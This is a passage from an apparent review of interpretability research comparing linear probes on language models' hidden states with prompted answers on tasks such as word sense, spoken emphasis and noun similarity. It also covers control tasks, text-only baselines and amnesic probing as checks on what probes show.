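String probability beat the probe by more than 13 points. It also beat the probe for GPT-2, scoring 63.5% with the XL version against the probe's 41%, although Zhao and colleagues don't specify which size of GPT-2 they used. Since string probabilities come from the output layer, the knowledge needed for analogies must reach the output. The lettered question failed to elicit it, and the probe recovered only part of it.

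These scores don't cleanly measure how well a model handles analogies, because the wrong options are often easy to spot. Ushio and colleagues built two of the three wrong options by pairing words from the same side of a relation, which for "Paris" and "France" might mean two cities or two countries. This is probably why a method that ignores the stem reaches 42.7%, slightly more than GPT-2's probe. When the researchers masked one word of every option, BERT-large still chose correctly 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 67.9% with both words visible and tuned scoring. The probes still outperform the lettered queries, but knowledge of the relations may explain little of that advantage.

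### Practice at answering

Zhao and colleagues present their results as a warning about using language models as chatbots. BERT and GPT-2 were never intended for that use, and neither was trained to answer questions. Their low query scores show that such models respond poorly to these prompts, but are weak evidence about a model trained as an assistant.

T5 differs because its final models were pre-trained on supervised tasks as well as ordinary text, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). WiC was one of the tasks in the study. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page for *t5-large* also lists word sense disambiguation among the model's supervised training tasks. In T5's format, a WiC item began with the label "wic" and named each part of the input, and the model had to answer "True" or "False".

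Zhao and colleagues don't specify which release of T5 they used. If it was this one, the model had already been trained on WiC, but in a different format and with different answer words. The score of 50% might then mean that T5-large couldn't apply what it had learned to an unfamiliar prompt. With further training on WiC in its own format, T5-large reached 69.3% and T5-small 66.9%, both above the scores of their probes. Some of the information in the hidden states may also come from the labelled examples in the earlier training. But there is little sign that this helped T5, because its probes did no better than BERT's.

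To see whether more training would narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues tested Flan-T5-large, a version of T5-large trained further on many tasks written as instructions. They tested it only on WiC.

| Model | Query (%) | Probe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Flan-T5-large | 59 | 68 | 9 |

The query improved by nine points and the probe by three. If the test set had 1,400 items, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues take the result to mean that fine-tuning helps a model direct its knowledge to the output. That fits the numbers, but they also note that Flan-T5's training data included WiC. The improvement might therefore come from training on this task, and the experiment can't show how much instruction training would help with a task the model hadn't seen.

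### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy on WiC for three of the models. The probes were better calibrated than the queries, and BERT and T5 were better calibrated than GPT-2. The paper gives no numerical measure of calibration error, so the size of these differences is unclear.

This result adds little to the accuracy scores. When a query is right only half the time, any answer given with high confidence makes its calibration worse. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues conclude that either fine-tuning or calibration improves accuracy to some extent. Their Flan-T5 experiment supports this for fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether recalibrating the queries improves accuracy.

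## Word-level comparisons in current models

The models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2018 and 2019, and most had not been trained to answer questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, compared a probe with queries on a much newer open model, Qwen3.8 27B. The task was to predict which words a person emphasises when reading a sentence aloud. Each label belongs to one word in its context, although emphasis isn't word meaning in the narrow sense. The probe and the query had to choose among the same labels.

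### Which words a reader emphasises

The recordings came from LibriTTS, a collection of English audiobooks with their text. Software combined the pitch, loudness and length of each word into a score, and cut-offs at 0.4 and 1.2 divided the words into three classes: non-prominent, prominent and very prominent. Of the 90,000 words in the test set, about 48% are non-prominent, 27% prominent and 25% very prominent. The language model received only the text, so it had to predict from the wording how prominent each word would be when read aloud.

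The text settles only part of this. Words like "river" usually get more emphasis than words like "of", but readers also make their own choices, and two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. This limits what any text model can achieve. Suppose that readers give a word the three labels with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Two independent readers agree with probability Σp², and a model that always predicts the likeliest label is right with probability max p. Because

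Σp² ≤ max p ≤ √(Σp²),

the best possible accuracy lies somewhere between 63.8% and 79.9%. The best text models in the study, two fine-tuned encoders, reached 68.8%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3.8 27B, using recordings of 116,263 utterances, and chose the best layer using separate data. They trained the same probe on the context-free embeddings that enter the first layer. To query the model, they gave it up to 500 worked examples and a sentence with numbered words, asked for one label per word, and took the most probable label. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two-way task merges the two prominent classes.

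| Method | Three-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Most common class for every word | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0 | 80.7 |
| Probe on context-free embeddings | 62.9 | 81.2 |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7 | 82.3 |
| Query, no examples | 58.6 | 78.8 |
| Query, 500 examples | 62.0 | 78.3 |

Context added 3.8 points to the probe's three-way accuracy. Even with 500 examples, the query scored 4.7 points below the probe and only matched the second row, a lookup table that ignores context. The larger commercial models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 did no better, scoring between 59.4% and 60.5% with up to ten examples.

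Losing to a lookup table is less serious than it sounds, because the table summarises about two million labelled words, while 500 examples contain roughly 9,000. The probe had the same advantage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that a probe is a measuring instrument, so giving it fewer labels would make the measurement less precise without making the comparison fairer. This is a good defence of using the probe to test whether the hidden states contain information from the context, and the embedding-layer probe is the right control for that test. It is a less convincing defence of the size of the gap, since some of the 4.7 points may come from what the probe learned about individual words and this particular scoring software.

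### Looking for a simpler explanation

Two further tests address much of this problem. The first tested whether the model had merely put the boundaries between the three levels in the wrong places. The researchers used labelled utterances to recalibrate the model's label probabilities. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.3%, and 50 utterances worked about as well as 500. Misplaced boundaries can explain large gaps on other tasks, but they explain little of the gap here.

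The second test removed the advantage of knowing how a word is usually read. It used 948 words that each occur at least ten times in the test set, sometimes emphasised and sometimes not. For each word, the researchers calculated the AUC for distinguishing its emphasised and unemphasised occurrences. A lookup table would score exactly 0.5 on this measure.

| Method | Average AUC within a word |
|---|---|
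| Probe on context-free embeddings | 0.52 |
| Query, no examples | 0.53 |
| Classifier that sees only the word's position | 0.54 |
| Query, 500 examples | 0.63 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.69 |

The prompted answers use the context, and the examples help a good deal. The query closes about 63% of the gap between the embedding-layer probe and the best probe. The rest of the gap remained when the researchers left out final words and words before punctuation, so it doesn't come only from the ends of phrases, where readers naturally slow down.

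When the query's answer differed from a word's usual label, it was right 39.5% of the time, while the usual label would have been right 39.8% of the time. The answers tended to differ where the usual label was unreliable, but the alternatives weren't right often enough to improve accuracy. The three commercial models also relied heavily on the rule of thumb that emphasis tends to fall late in a phrase. GPT-4o put 81% of sentence-final words in the highest class, compared with 32% in the recordings. The instructions had mentioned this rule, but the commercial models overused it even when the instructions left it out.

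To test whether the wording of the question was the problem, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked the model which words a reader would say longest and loudest, which is closer to what the software measured. They also had it compare the words of a sentence two at a time. Neither version beat the original. They think the most likely explanation is that the model gives a plausible reading of the sentence, while the labels record how one person happened to read it. This fits the errors, but the probe had no access to the reader's speech either. The probe could learn from its labels what the software counts as emphasis, whereas the model had to infer this from the examples in its prompt. Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference between what the model and the software treat as emphasis.

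The same study found a much larger gap that is easier to explain. Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts recordings as well as text, had a probe accuracy of 74.4%. Its instruction-tuned version scored 39.2% when prompted with the recording, below the 48% it would have scored by always choosing the most common class. When the researchers let it answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly copied out the numbered words without labelling them. The 35-point gap mainly shows that the model couldn't do the task in the form requested.

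### Comparing similarities between words

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the words a model treats as similar in its answers are also similar in its hidden states. It covers 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike emphasis labels, the similarity of two nouns has no correct answer to check against.

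The models did two tasks. In the *forced-choice* task, a model saw one noun and 16 candidates and had to pick the two candidates most closely related to it. It answered 313 such questions per noun, so that every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate. In the *free-association* task, the model saw a noun and had to produce five related words. It did this 126 times per noun, with random sampling. Each task gave roughly 600 usable responses per noun.

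The results can't be compared with hidden states number by number, because a hidden state has thousands of positions that don't correspond to individual responses. *Representational similarity analysis* avoids this problem by comparing only the similarities between items. The researchers described each noun by how often the model gave each response to it, giving less weight to responses that were common for all nouns. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of nouns, once from these responses and once from the hidden states at a given layer. Three invented pairs illustrate the method.

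| Pair | Similarity in the answers | Similarity in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| dog, violin | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| cat, violin | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The final step is to correlate the two columns:

r = corr(S_answers(i, j), S_hidden(i, j)), over pairs of different words i and j.

Here r is above 0.99 because the same pairs are relatively close and relatively distant in both columns, although no number in one column equals its neighbour in the other. In the real study, Schiekiera and colleagues first subtracted the average hidden state from every noun's vector, because hidden states tend to point in a similar direction, which makes unrelated words look alike. They then estimated r from 500,000 pairs. The next table gives the correlations with a model's hidden states, averaged over models, layers and four ways of extracting the hidden states.

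| Source of the other set of similarities | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, with one fixed vector per word | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

### How the form of the question matters

A model's forced choices matched its hidden states far better than its free associations did, even though the two tasks produced about the same number of responses. The main reason seems to be that the forced choices were more varied and came from a shared list. Each candidate appeared only once per noun, so 600 choices gave 600 different words, all from the same list of 5,000. In free association, the models often repeated responses, giving an average of only 22 different words per noun across 126 attempts, drawn from an open vocabulary. Two related nouns might then share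 few responses, and their calculated similarity would be close to zero regardless of their hidden states.

Forced choice also collects information about weak relations. Sixteen randomly chosen candidates will often include nothing closely related to the noun, so the model has to choose among distantly related words. Free association shows only the strongest relations. The difference between the tasks was largest for abstract nouns, such as words for thoughts and feelings, and smaller for concrete ones, such as words for plants, animals and food.

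Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choices recover about 58% of the alignment that the other models' hidden states achieve (a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.74). This somewhat overstates the result, since squaring the correlations to compare explained variance gives about a third. The other models' hidden states also predict a model's hidden states much better than any of the model's own answers do. Much of what the forced choices reveal may be structure that all these models share.

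To test this, the researchers tried to predict the similarity of new words in a model's hidden states from FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states. They then added the model's own answers as a predictor. Forced choices raised the explained variance (R²) by 0.022 on average, and free associations by only 0.002, so the forced choices contain a little information that the shared structure doesn't. But the researchers did not test whether another model's forced choices would have helped just as much. Song and colleagues made that kind of comparison for grammar and found no advantage for a model's own answers.

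None of these correlations is a query–probe gap, and a correlation of 0.43 doesn't mean that 57% of what a model represents is missing from its answers. The similarities between hidden states also depend on the context they are taken from. Their mean correlation with forced choice was 0.35 when each noun's hidden states were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when the hidden state came from the instructions of the forced-choice task. The best layers were about 72% of the way through the network for the averaged sentences and about 30% for prompts that focused on the word.

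### Where word sense is clearest

The choice of layer matters in the same way for word sense. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested each of the 32 layers of Llama 2, an open decoder-only model from 2023, on the Word-in-Context dataset. Like Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, they applied a cut-off to the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences. They tuned the cut-off for each layer on 638 development items and did not train a probe.

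The hidden states came from three kinds of text. The first was the original sentence. The second was the sentence written twice, with the hidden state taken from the target word's second occurrence so that the whole sentence came before it. The third was a prompt asking what the word means "in one word", with the hidden state taken from the colon at the end.

| Model and text | Best accuracy (%) | Best layer |
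|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original sentence | 63.6 | 11 |
| Llama 2, sentence repeated | 68.1 | 8 |
| Llama 2, prompt asking for the meaning | 72.7 | 21 |
| BERT-large, original sentence | 71.0 | 22 |

For the first two kinds of text, Llama 2's accuracy rose through the lower layers and then fell. Liu, Kong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a decoder-only model must predict the next word at each position. At the word "bank", for example, the lower layers use the context to determine what "bank" means, and the upper layers increasingly prepare to predict the next word, for which the exact sense of "bank" may not matter much. BERT doesn't have this conflict because it learned to recover the word at the masked position itself.

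The prompt asking for the meaning supports this explanation. The word after its final colon should name the sense, so predicting that word requires the upper layers to represent the sense, and accuracy rose steadily towards those layers. Accuracy also rose this way at the token before the target word in the repeated sentence, where the model was about to predict that word. The upper layers therefore represent word sense when the next prediction depends on it.

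This helps explain how a probe and a query can disagree about a word. The probe can read the word's own position at a lower layer, where its sense is clearest. The query depends on the last position of the prompt, so the model has to carry the information there and make it available to the output layer. Where the probe reads also matters when comparing architectures. Zhao and colleagues didn't report which layer they probed, and GPT-2's poor result on this task could be partly due to an unfavourable layer.

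Attention to later words is only a partial solution for decoder-only models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama that other researchers had retrained to attend in both directions. These models' hidden states held more information about later words but less about earlier ones. On Word-in-Context, attending in both directions helped the 7-billion-parameter model but hurt the 1.3-billion one. Results were best after further training that moved the representations of texts with similar meanings closer together and those of other texts further apart. With that training, a simple cosine similarity from the smaller model beat both sizes of BERT. The paper used only the last layer, which, judging by the Llama 2 results, is probably not the best one to use in the original models.

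### Lower layers, middle layers and newer models

At least one encoder represents word sense most clearly in its middle layers, so the pattern in Llama 2 isn't part of a neat split in which encoders represent sense at the top and decoders near the bottom. In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) averaged the hidden states for each sense and assigned new uses of a word to the sense with the most similar average. The best encoder, DeBERTa-v3, was most accurate at its seventh and eighth layers, which the paper reports were about 15 percentage points more accurate than the output layer.

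In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared how decoder-only models represent words such as "bank" and "mouse" in two contexts. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between a word's two hidden states was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers. GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same rise and fall. Yet the next-word predictions for the two contexts, read off at each layer, differed most in the late layers. A distinction can therefore look smaller by cosine distance in the layers where it affects the output most.

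Scott and colleagues see this as an explanation for a mismatch that Capone and colleagues reported in 2024. Instruction-tuned models rated the similarity of ambiguous words somewhat as people do, but these ratings only weakly matched the similarity of the models' own hidden states. If Capone's team compared hidden states from a late layer, cosine similarity could have missed distinctions that still affected the answers.

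However, some of the test sentences can't show how a decoder-only model handles word sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so it can't affect the hidden state for "bank". The distance between that state and the one for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the different words before "bank", whether or not those words indicate its sense. Scott and colleagues also copied a word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and found that, in late layers, this changed the predictions almost completely. But one of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is identical up to "bank", so swapping that word's hidden states should have no effect. Other pairs put the clue first, as in "my wireless mouse". The general finding about distance and prediction may well hold, but the evidence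 that it concerns word sense is weaker than the paper suggests.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Probe accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, and then rose again before falling near the output. Performance on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped in the middle. These newer models therefore don't simply move from word forms to meanings as depth increases, and a probe's best layer has to be found by experiment for each model and task.

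### Asking current models about word sense

Prompted answers about word sense have improved so much that probes now have little room to outperform them on the standard English test. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) showed 57 models a word in a sentence and asked them to choose its sense from a numbered list taken from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The best model scored 95.6%, so a probe on that model could beat prompting by at most 4.4 points.

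In early 2025, GPT-4o had scored 83.2% on the same benchmark, before the benchmark's latest corrections. Part of the improvement comes from these corrections. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 doubtful items out of 4,917, which led to 211 new labels and 56 removals. In one reviewed item, "the talks for the past week", the old label defined "week" as seven days beginning on Sunday, while all three reviewers chose any period of seven days. Since the researchers used models to find the doubtful items, the corrections favour language models to some extent. But they affect only about 5% of the test, too little to account for a rise of more than 12 points.

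The list of senses makes the task easier than answering unaided, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge. It shows the model which distinctions the test requires, as a list also did for the smaller open models in the study by Zhou and colleagues. An open question can work even better if any correct explanation counts. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models explained words in context with up to 98% accuracy, and did best when they could explain freely. By contrast, the open task revealed much less about similarities between nouns. A map of 5,000 nouns needs comparable answers about all of them, while a free explanation only has to get one meaning right.

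Older models' free-form answers could contain information that their yes-or-no answers didn't. Hayashi (2024), in *Reassessing Semantic Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models through the Word-in-Context Task*, had GPT-3 and GPT-4 describe how a word's meanings in two sentences compare, and trained a classifier on the descriptions. The classifier did far better with GPT-3's descriptions than GPT-3 did when asked directly, but with GPT-4's descriptions it did slightly worse than GPT-4 did when asked directly.

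The errors that remain in the best models are also harder to interpret. The three lexicographers all agreed on a sense for only 124 of the 363 doubtful items. On such items, a probe trained on enough labelled examples might still beat the query by learning where the dictionary draws its finest distinctions, even if the model had fully understood the sentence.

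## What a trained probe can and cannot show

A probe usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while a query comes with few or none. A gap between their results may therefore reflect what the probe learned from the labels rather than information that the model has but fails to output. Even if the hidden states do contain the information, the model might never use it.

### Giving the query the same labels

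A probe can learn from labels where a dataset's category boundaries lie, but it can also learn patterns unrelated to the task. Suppose the word "always" appears more often in a quiz's false statements than in its true ones. Hidden states carry information about the words in a statement, so a probe could learn to rate statements containing "always" as less likely to be true. A language model prompted with one statement at a time has no access to this pattern.

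Liu and colleagues gave the query a similar advantage by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on questions with their correct answers. The last column of the table is the probe's score plus the difference they report. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Query, original model | Probe, original model | Query, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 67.5 |

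The fine-tuned queries beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Before fine-tuning, the queries had trailed the probe by 12 points on CREAK. A probe's advantage over an untrained query therefore doesn't show a fixed limit on what the model's output can express.

But the result doesn't show that the original gap came entirely from the labels. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so the new model may compute things that the old one didn't. One could instead freeze the network and train only the output vectors for the two answer words, but a query already amounts to a linear probe on the final hidden state, so this would be another way of training a probe. Training a probe and teaching a model to answer differ mainly in how many weights are trained on the labels and where those weights are.

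### Control tasks and selectivity

How much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising labels? To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the *control task*, which keeps the texts and the set of labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control might make every "dog" an adverb and every "run" a preposition, whatever the sentence. Knowing English doesn't help with this. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering the label it had in training. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

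selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. They drew the random tags with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, so that common tags were equally easy to guess in both tasks. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
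|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but it could also learn arbitrary tags for most words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised many of the arbitrary tags. Dropout, a common way to limit memorisation, did not reliably make the larger probes more selective.

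Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which are easier to identify there. When they passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points.

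Zhao and colleagues did not include this check in their study of names. Low selectivity would not prove that the hidden states lack the property, though. As Barez and colleagues explain in their survey, it leaves open whether the probe used the property or something else.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind the control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assume that the representations can't contain random labels, so only the probe can learn them. But each control label is determined by the word it belongs to, and hidden states contain information about the word. A high control score may therefore reflect that information as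 much as the probe's own ability to learn the labels.

The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position can't help a probe tell those states apart. The probes' AUC averaged 0.26 higher than the second control's on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 higher on Llama 3.1 8B, so they were detecting more than position.

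### Classifiers that see only the text

Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in training and in the test. Most questions and factual statements appear only once, so a random label for one gives no clue about the label for another. Any probe would therefore score at chance on such a control, even one that relied on surface patterns. For these tasks, a more useful check is a *text-only baseline*, a classifier trained on the same labels without access to the model's hidden states.

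Villuri and colleagues found that such a baseline, using ten features of the visible answer text, matched or beat hidden-state probes when a model had generated the answers. They designed one of their own tasks so that a classifier could not succeed from the answer text alone. In this task, an ant moves around a grid, and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions were the correct final positions from other items, so a classifier that saw only the proposed position did no better than chance.

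In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identified the steps in a model's written reasoning did better overall than text-only classifiers in all three models. The exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step for which models use stock phrases, where the text-only classifier did slightly better.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used text-only baselines to reassess how well a probe predicts a model's errors. The test had 784 questions, and the probe used the hidden state just before the model began its answer. The baselines could use the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points worse. Kazei took the probe's best result from 29 layers but the best of only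 four baselines, so a small lead would be likely even if the hidden states added no information.

The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, with the probe leading by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Correctness was also easier to predict in Llama 3.2 3B, where the probe beat the text baselines by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two other sets of questions. The value of hidden states therefore has to be measured separately for each model and task.

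### Which outside capabilities a request needs

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report gaps of 25 to 38 points between probes and prompts in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their subject is what a request to an AI agent requires from outside the model. Each request has three labels:

- *Source* records whether the agent has to look up outside information.
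- *Transformation* records whether it has to calculate, compare or otherwise process the information.
- *World effect* records whether the request is to change something, for example by booking a flight.

Asking which element has the symbol Fe requires none of these, while asking an agent to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one first requires all three. An answer counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

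Choo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each label on 1,600 labelled requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They chose each probe's layer using another 160 requests. To query the model, they gave it the definitions and four worked examples. On 920 new requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the prompted model.

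A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and pairs of adjacent words, reached 83.3% after training on the same 1,600 requests. Adding short sequences of letters raised this to 86.0%. Neither classifier had access to Llama, yet both beat its prompted answers. The probe beat the prompt by 26 points, and the better text classifier beat it by 18, which leaves 8 points that we can credit to the hidden states. This split is approximate, since the probe and the text classifier may be right about different requests. Llama may also represent some of the requirements that a text classifier can guess from the wording, but the probe's score on those requests is not evidence that it does.

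The text classifiers may have done well partly because wording was correlated with label in the training data. Half of the training requests came from a collection built mainly from existing benchmarks, where particular classes came from particular sources. For example, arithmetic problems came from one set of school maths questions. The other half came from scenarios that each supplied a request of every class, which should have weakened the correlation.

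The gap also varies a lot between the three labels:

| Label | Probe (%) | Four-example prompt (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.3 | 78.8 | 18.5 |
| Transformation | 97.3 | 88.8 | 8.5 |
| World effect | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.2 |
| All three correct | 94.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 |

World effect depends on a simple rule about the verbs in the request, and Llama's answers were almost as good as the probe's. The rules for source are less obvious. Under the definitions, a request to delete a named file needs no outside information, even though the file is outside the model, but a request to order from the nearest pizza shop does. The four worked examples offered little help, because three needed outside information, the fourth was a request to set an alarm, and none was a question the model could answer by itself. Much of the gap may therefore come from the probe having 1,600 examples to learn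 the rules from, while Llama had four. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this unequal access to labels and don't claim that the models would fail under every other prompt.

### Misleading wording

Choo and colleagues also built 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. One of them describes a report titled "Current Stock", states how many cables the report lists, and asks for that number. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. Another model checked the labels without seeing the intended ones. Choo and colleagues used none of these requests to train the probes or choose their layers.

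The next table gives the percentage of requests with all three labels correct. The text-only column shows the best of three baselines, one of which is a classifier built on sentence vectors from a separate model.

| Model | Main test: probe | Main test: text-only | Main test: prompt | Misleading wording: probe | Misleading wording: text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 38.6 |
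| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 59.7 | 62.3 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 60.9 | 38.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 38.6 |

The probes' lead over the best text-only baseline grew from 7–9 points on the main test to 20–24 points. This is the best evidence in the study that the hidden states contain information about the requirements beyond the words that usually go with them. But the probes' own scores also fell by 30 points or more, so they evidently relied on some of the same cues.

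Choo and colleagues report prompted answers only for the main test, so we don't know whether the query–probe gap persists when requests are worded misleadingly. Misleading wording might affect a model prompted with the definitions less than a probe trained on typical requests, in which case the gap could shrink or reverse.

### Information that a model does not use

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the probe found. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for use by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's predictions change. For example, if the model relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

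They remove it by training a linear probe for the property and deleting the direction it uses. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, they replace the hidden state h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

Now w · h′ = 0, so that probe can no longer use h′ to predict the property. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the process is repeated until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.

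Deleting hundreds of directions could damage a model regardless of what information they contained, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the correct labels for the property back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property could explain the damage.

The table shows results for the final layer of BERT-base, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. Accuracy was this high because each word was visible in the input. All figures are percentages.

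| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it affected the model's predictions. For example, a probe could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not harm the predictions. Six properties are too few to establish that probe accuracy and the effect of removal are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a model can represent something without using it at that point.

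The effect of removing a property can depend on the layer. When the researchers masked the words, so that BERT had to predict them from context, removing information about phrase boundaries from the final layer lowered accuracy by about one point. Removing it from certain middle layers lowered accuracy more. The model may already have used a property before the layer where a researcher removes it.

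The size of these effects also depends on how precisely the method removes a property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions hurt BERT more than deleting the property did, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT uses them. They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average hidden state and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all the linear information about the property.

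With these methods, removing any of the three properties still did more harm than removing random directions, but the effects were much smaller than before. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% with mean projection and to 90.2% with LEACE, compared with 61.9% in the original study. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but its predictions depend on them much less than the first experiment suggested. All three methods remove only linear information, so a model could still use information about these properties that is encoded nonlinearly.

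Showing that a model doesn't use the information a probe finds isn't always an objection to a claimed query–probe gap, because the claim may be precisely that the information fails to reach the answer. It becomes a problem when researchers describe the information as the model's belief or knowledge. Deleting the probe's direction can help separate two explanations of a gap. If the prompted answers stay the same, the model wasn't using that information to answer. If they change, the model was using it but combining it badly with other information. When a model answers at chance, as BERT does on word senses, its accuracy can hardly fall, so a researcher would have to look for changes in individual answers or their probabilities.

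### Adding a direction instead of removing it

Researchers can also push a hidden state along a direction and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Kazei did this on questions where Qwen3-1.7B had given a wrong answer, using directions linked to refusal. A push could make every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third of them were refusals. The rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced just as many refusals.

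Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction seems to control how a reply opens and not whether the model has the fact. Someone could easily mistake a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers for a detector of missing knowledge, and could not discover the mistake from the probe's accuracy alone. Three directions, found by different methods and 50 to 81 degrees apart, had similar effects. Changing a model's replies by pushing along a direction therefore doesn't show that it is the one direction in which the model stores a property.

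### Designing a more convincing comparison

The query and the probe should have access to the same labels, whether these are used as examples in the prompt, for fine-tuning, or to set a cut-off on the logit margin. Reporting both scores for several numbers of labels would help, because a gap that closes after 50 labels means something different from one that remains after thousands. The study of emphasis in speech partly did this, with up to 500 examples in the prompt.

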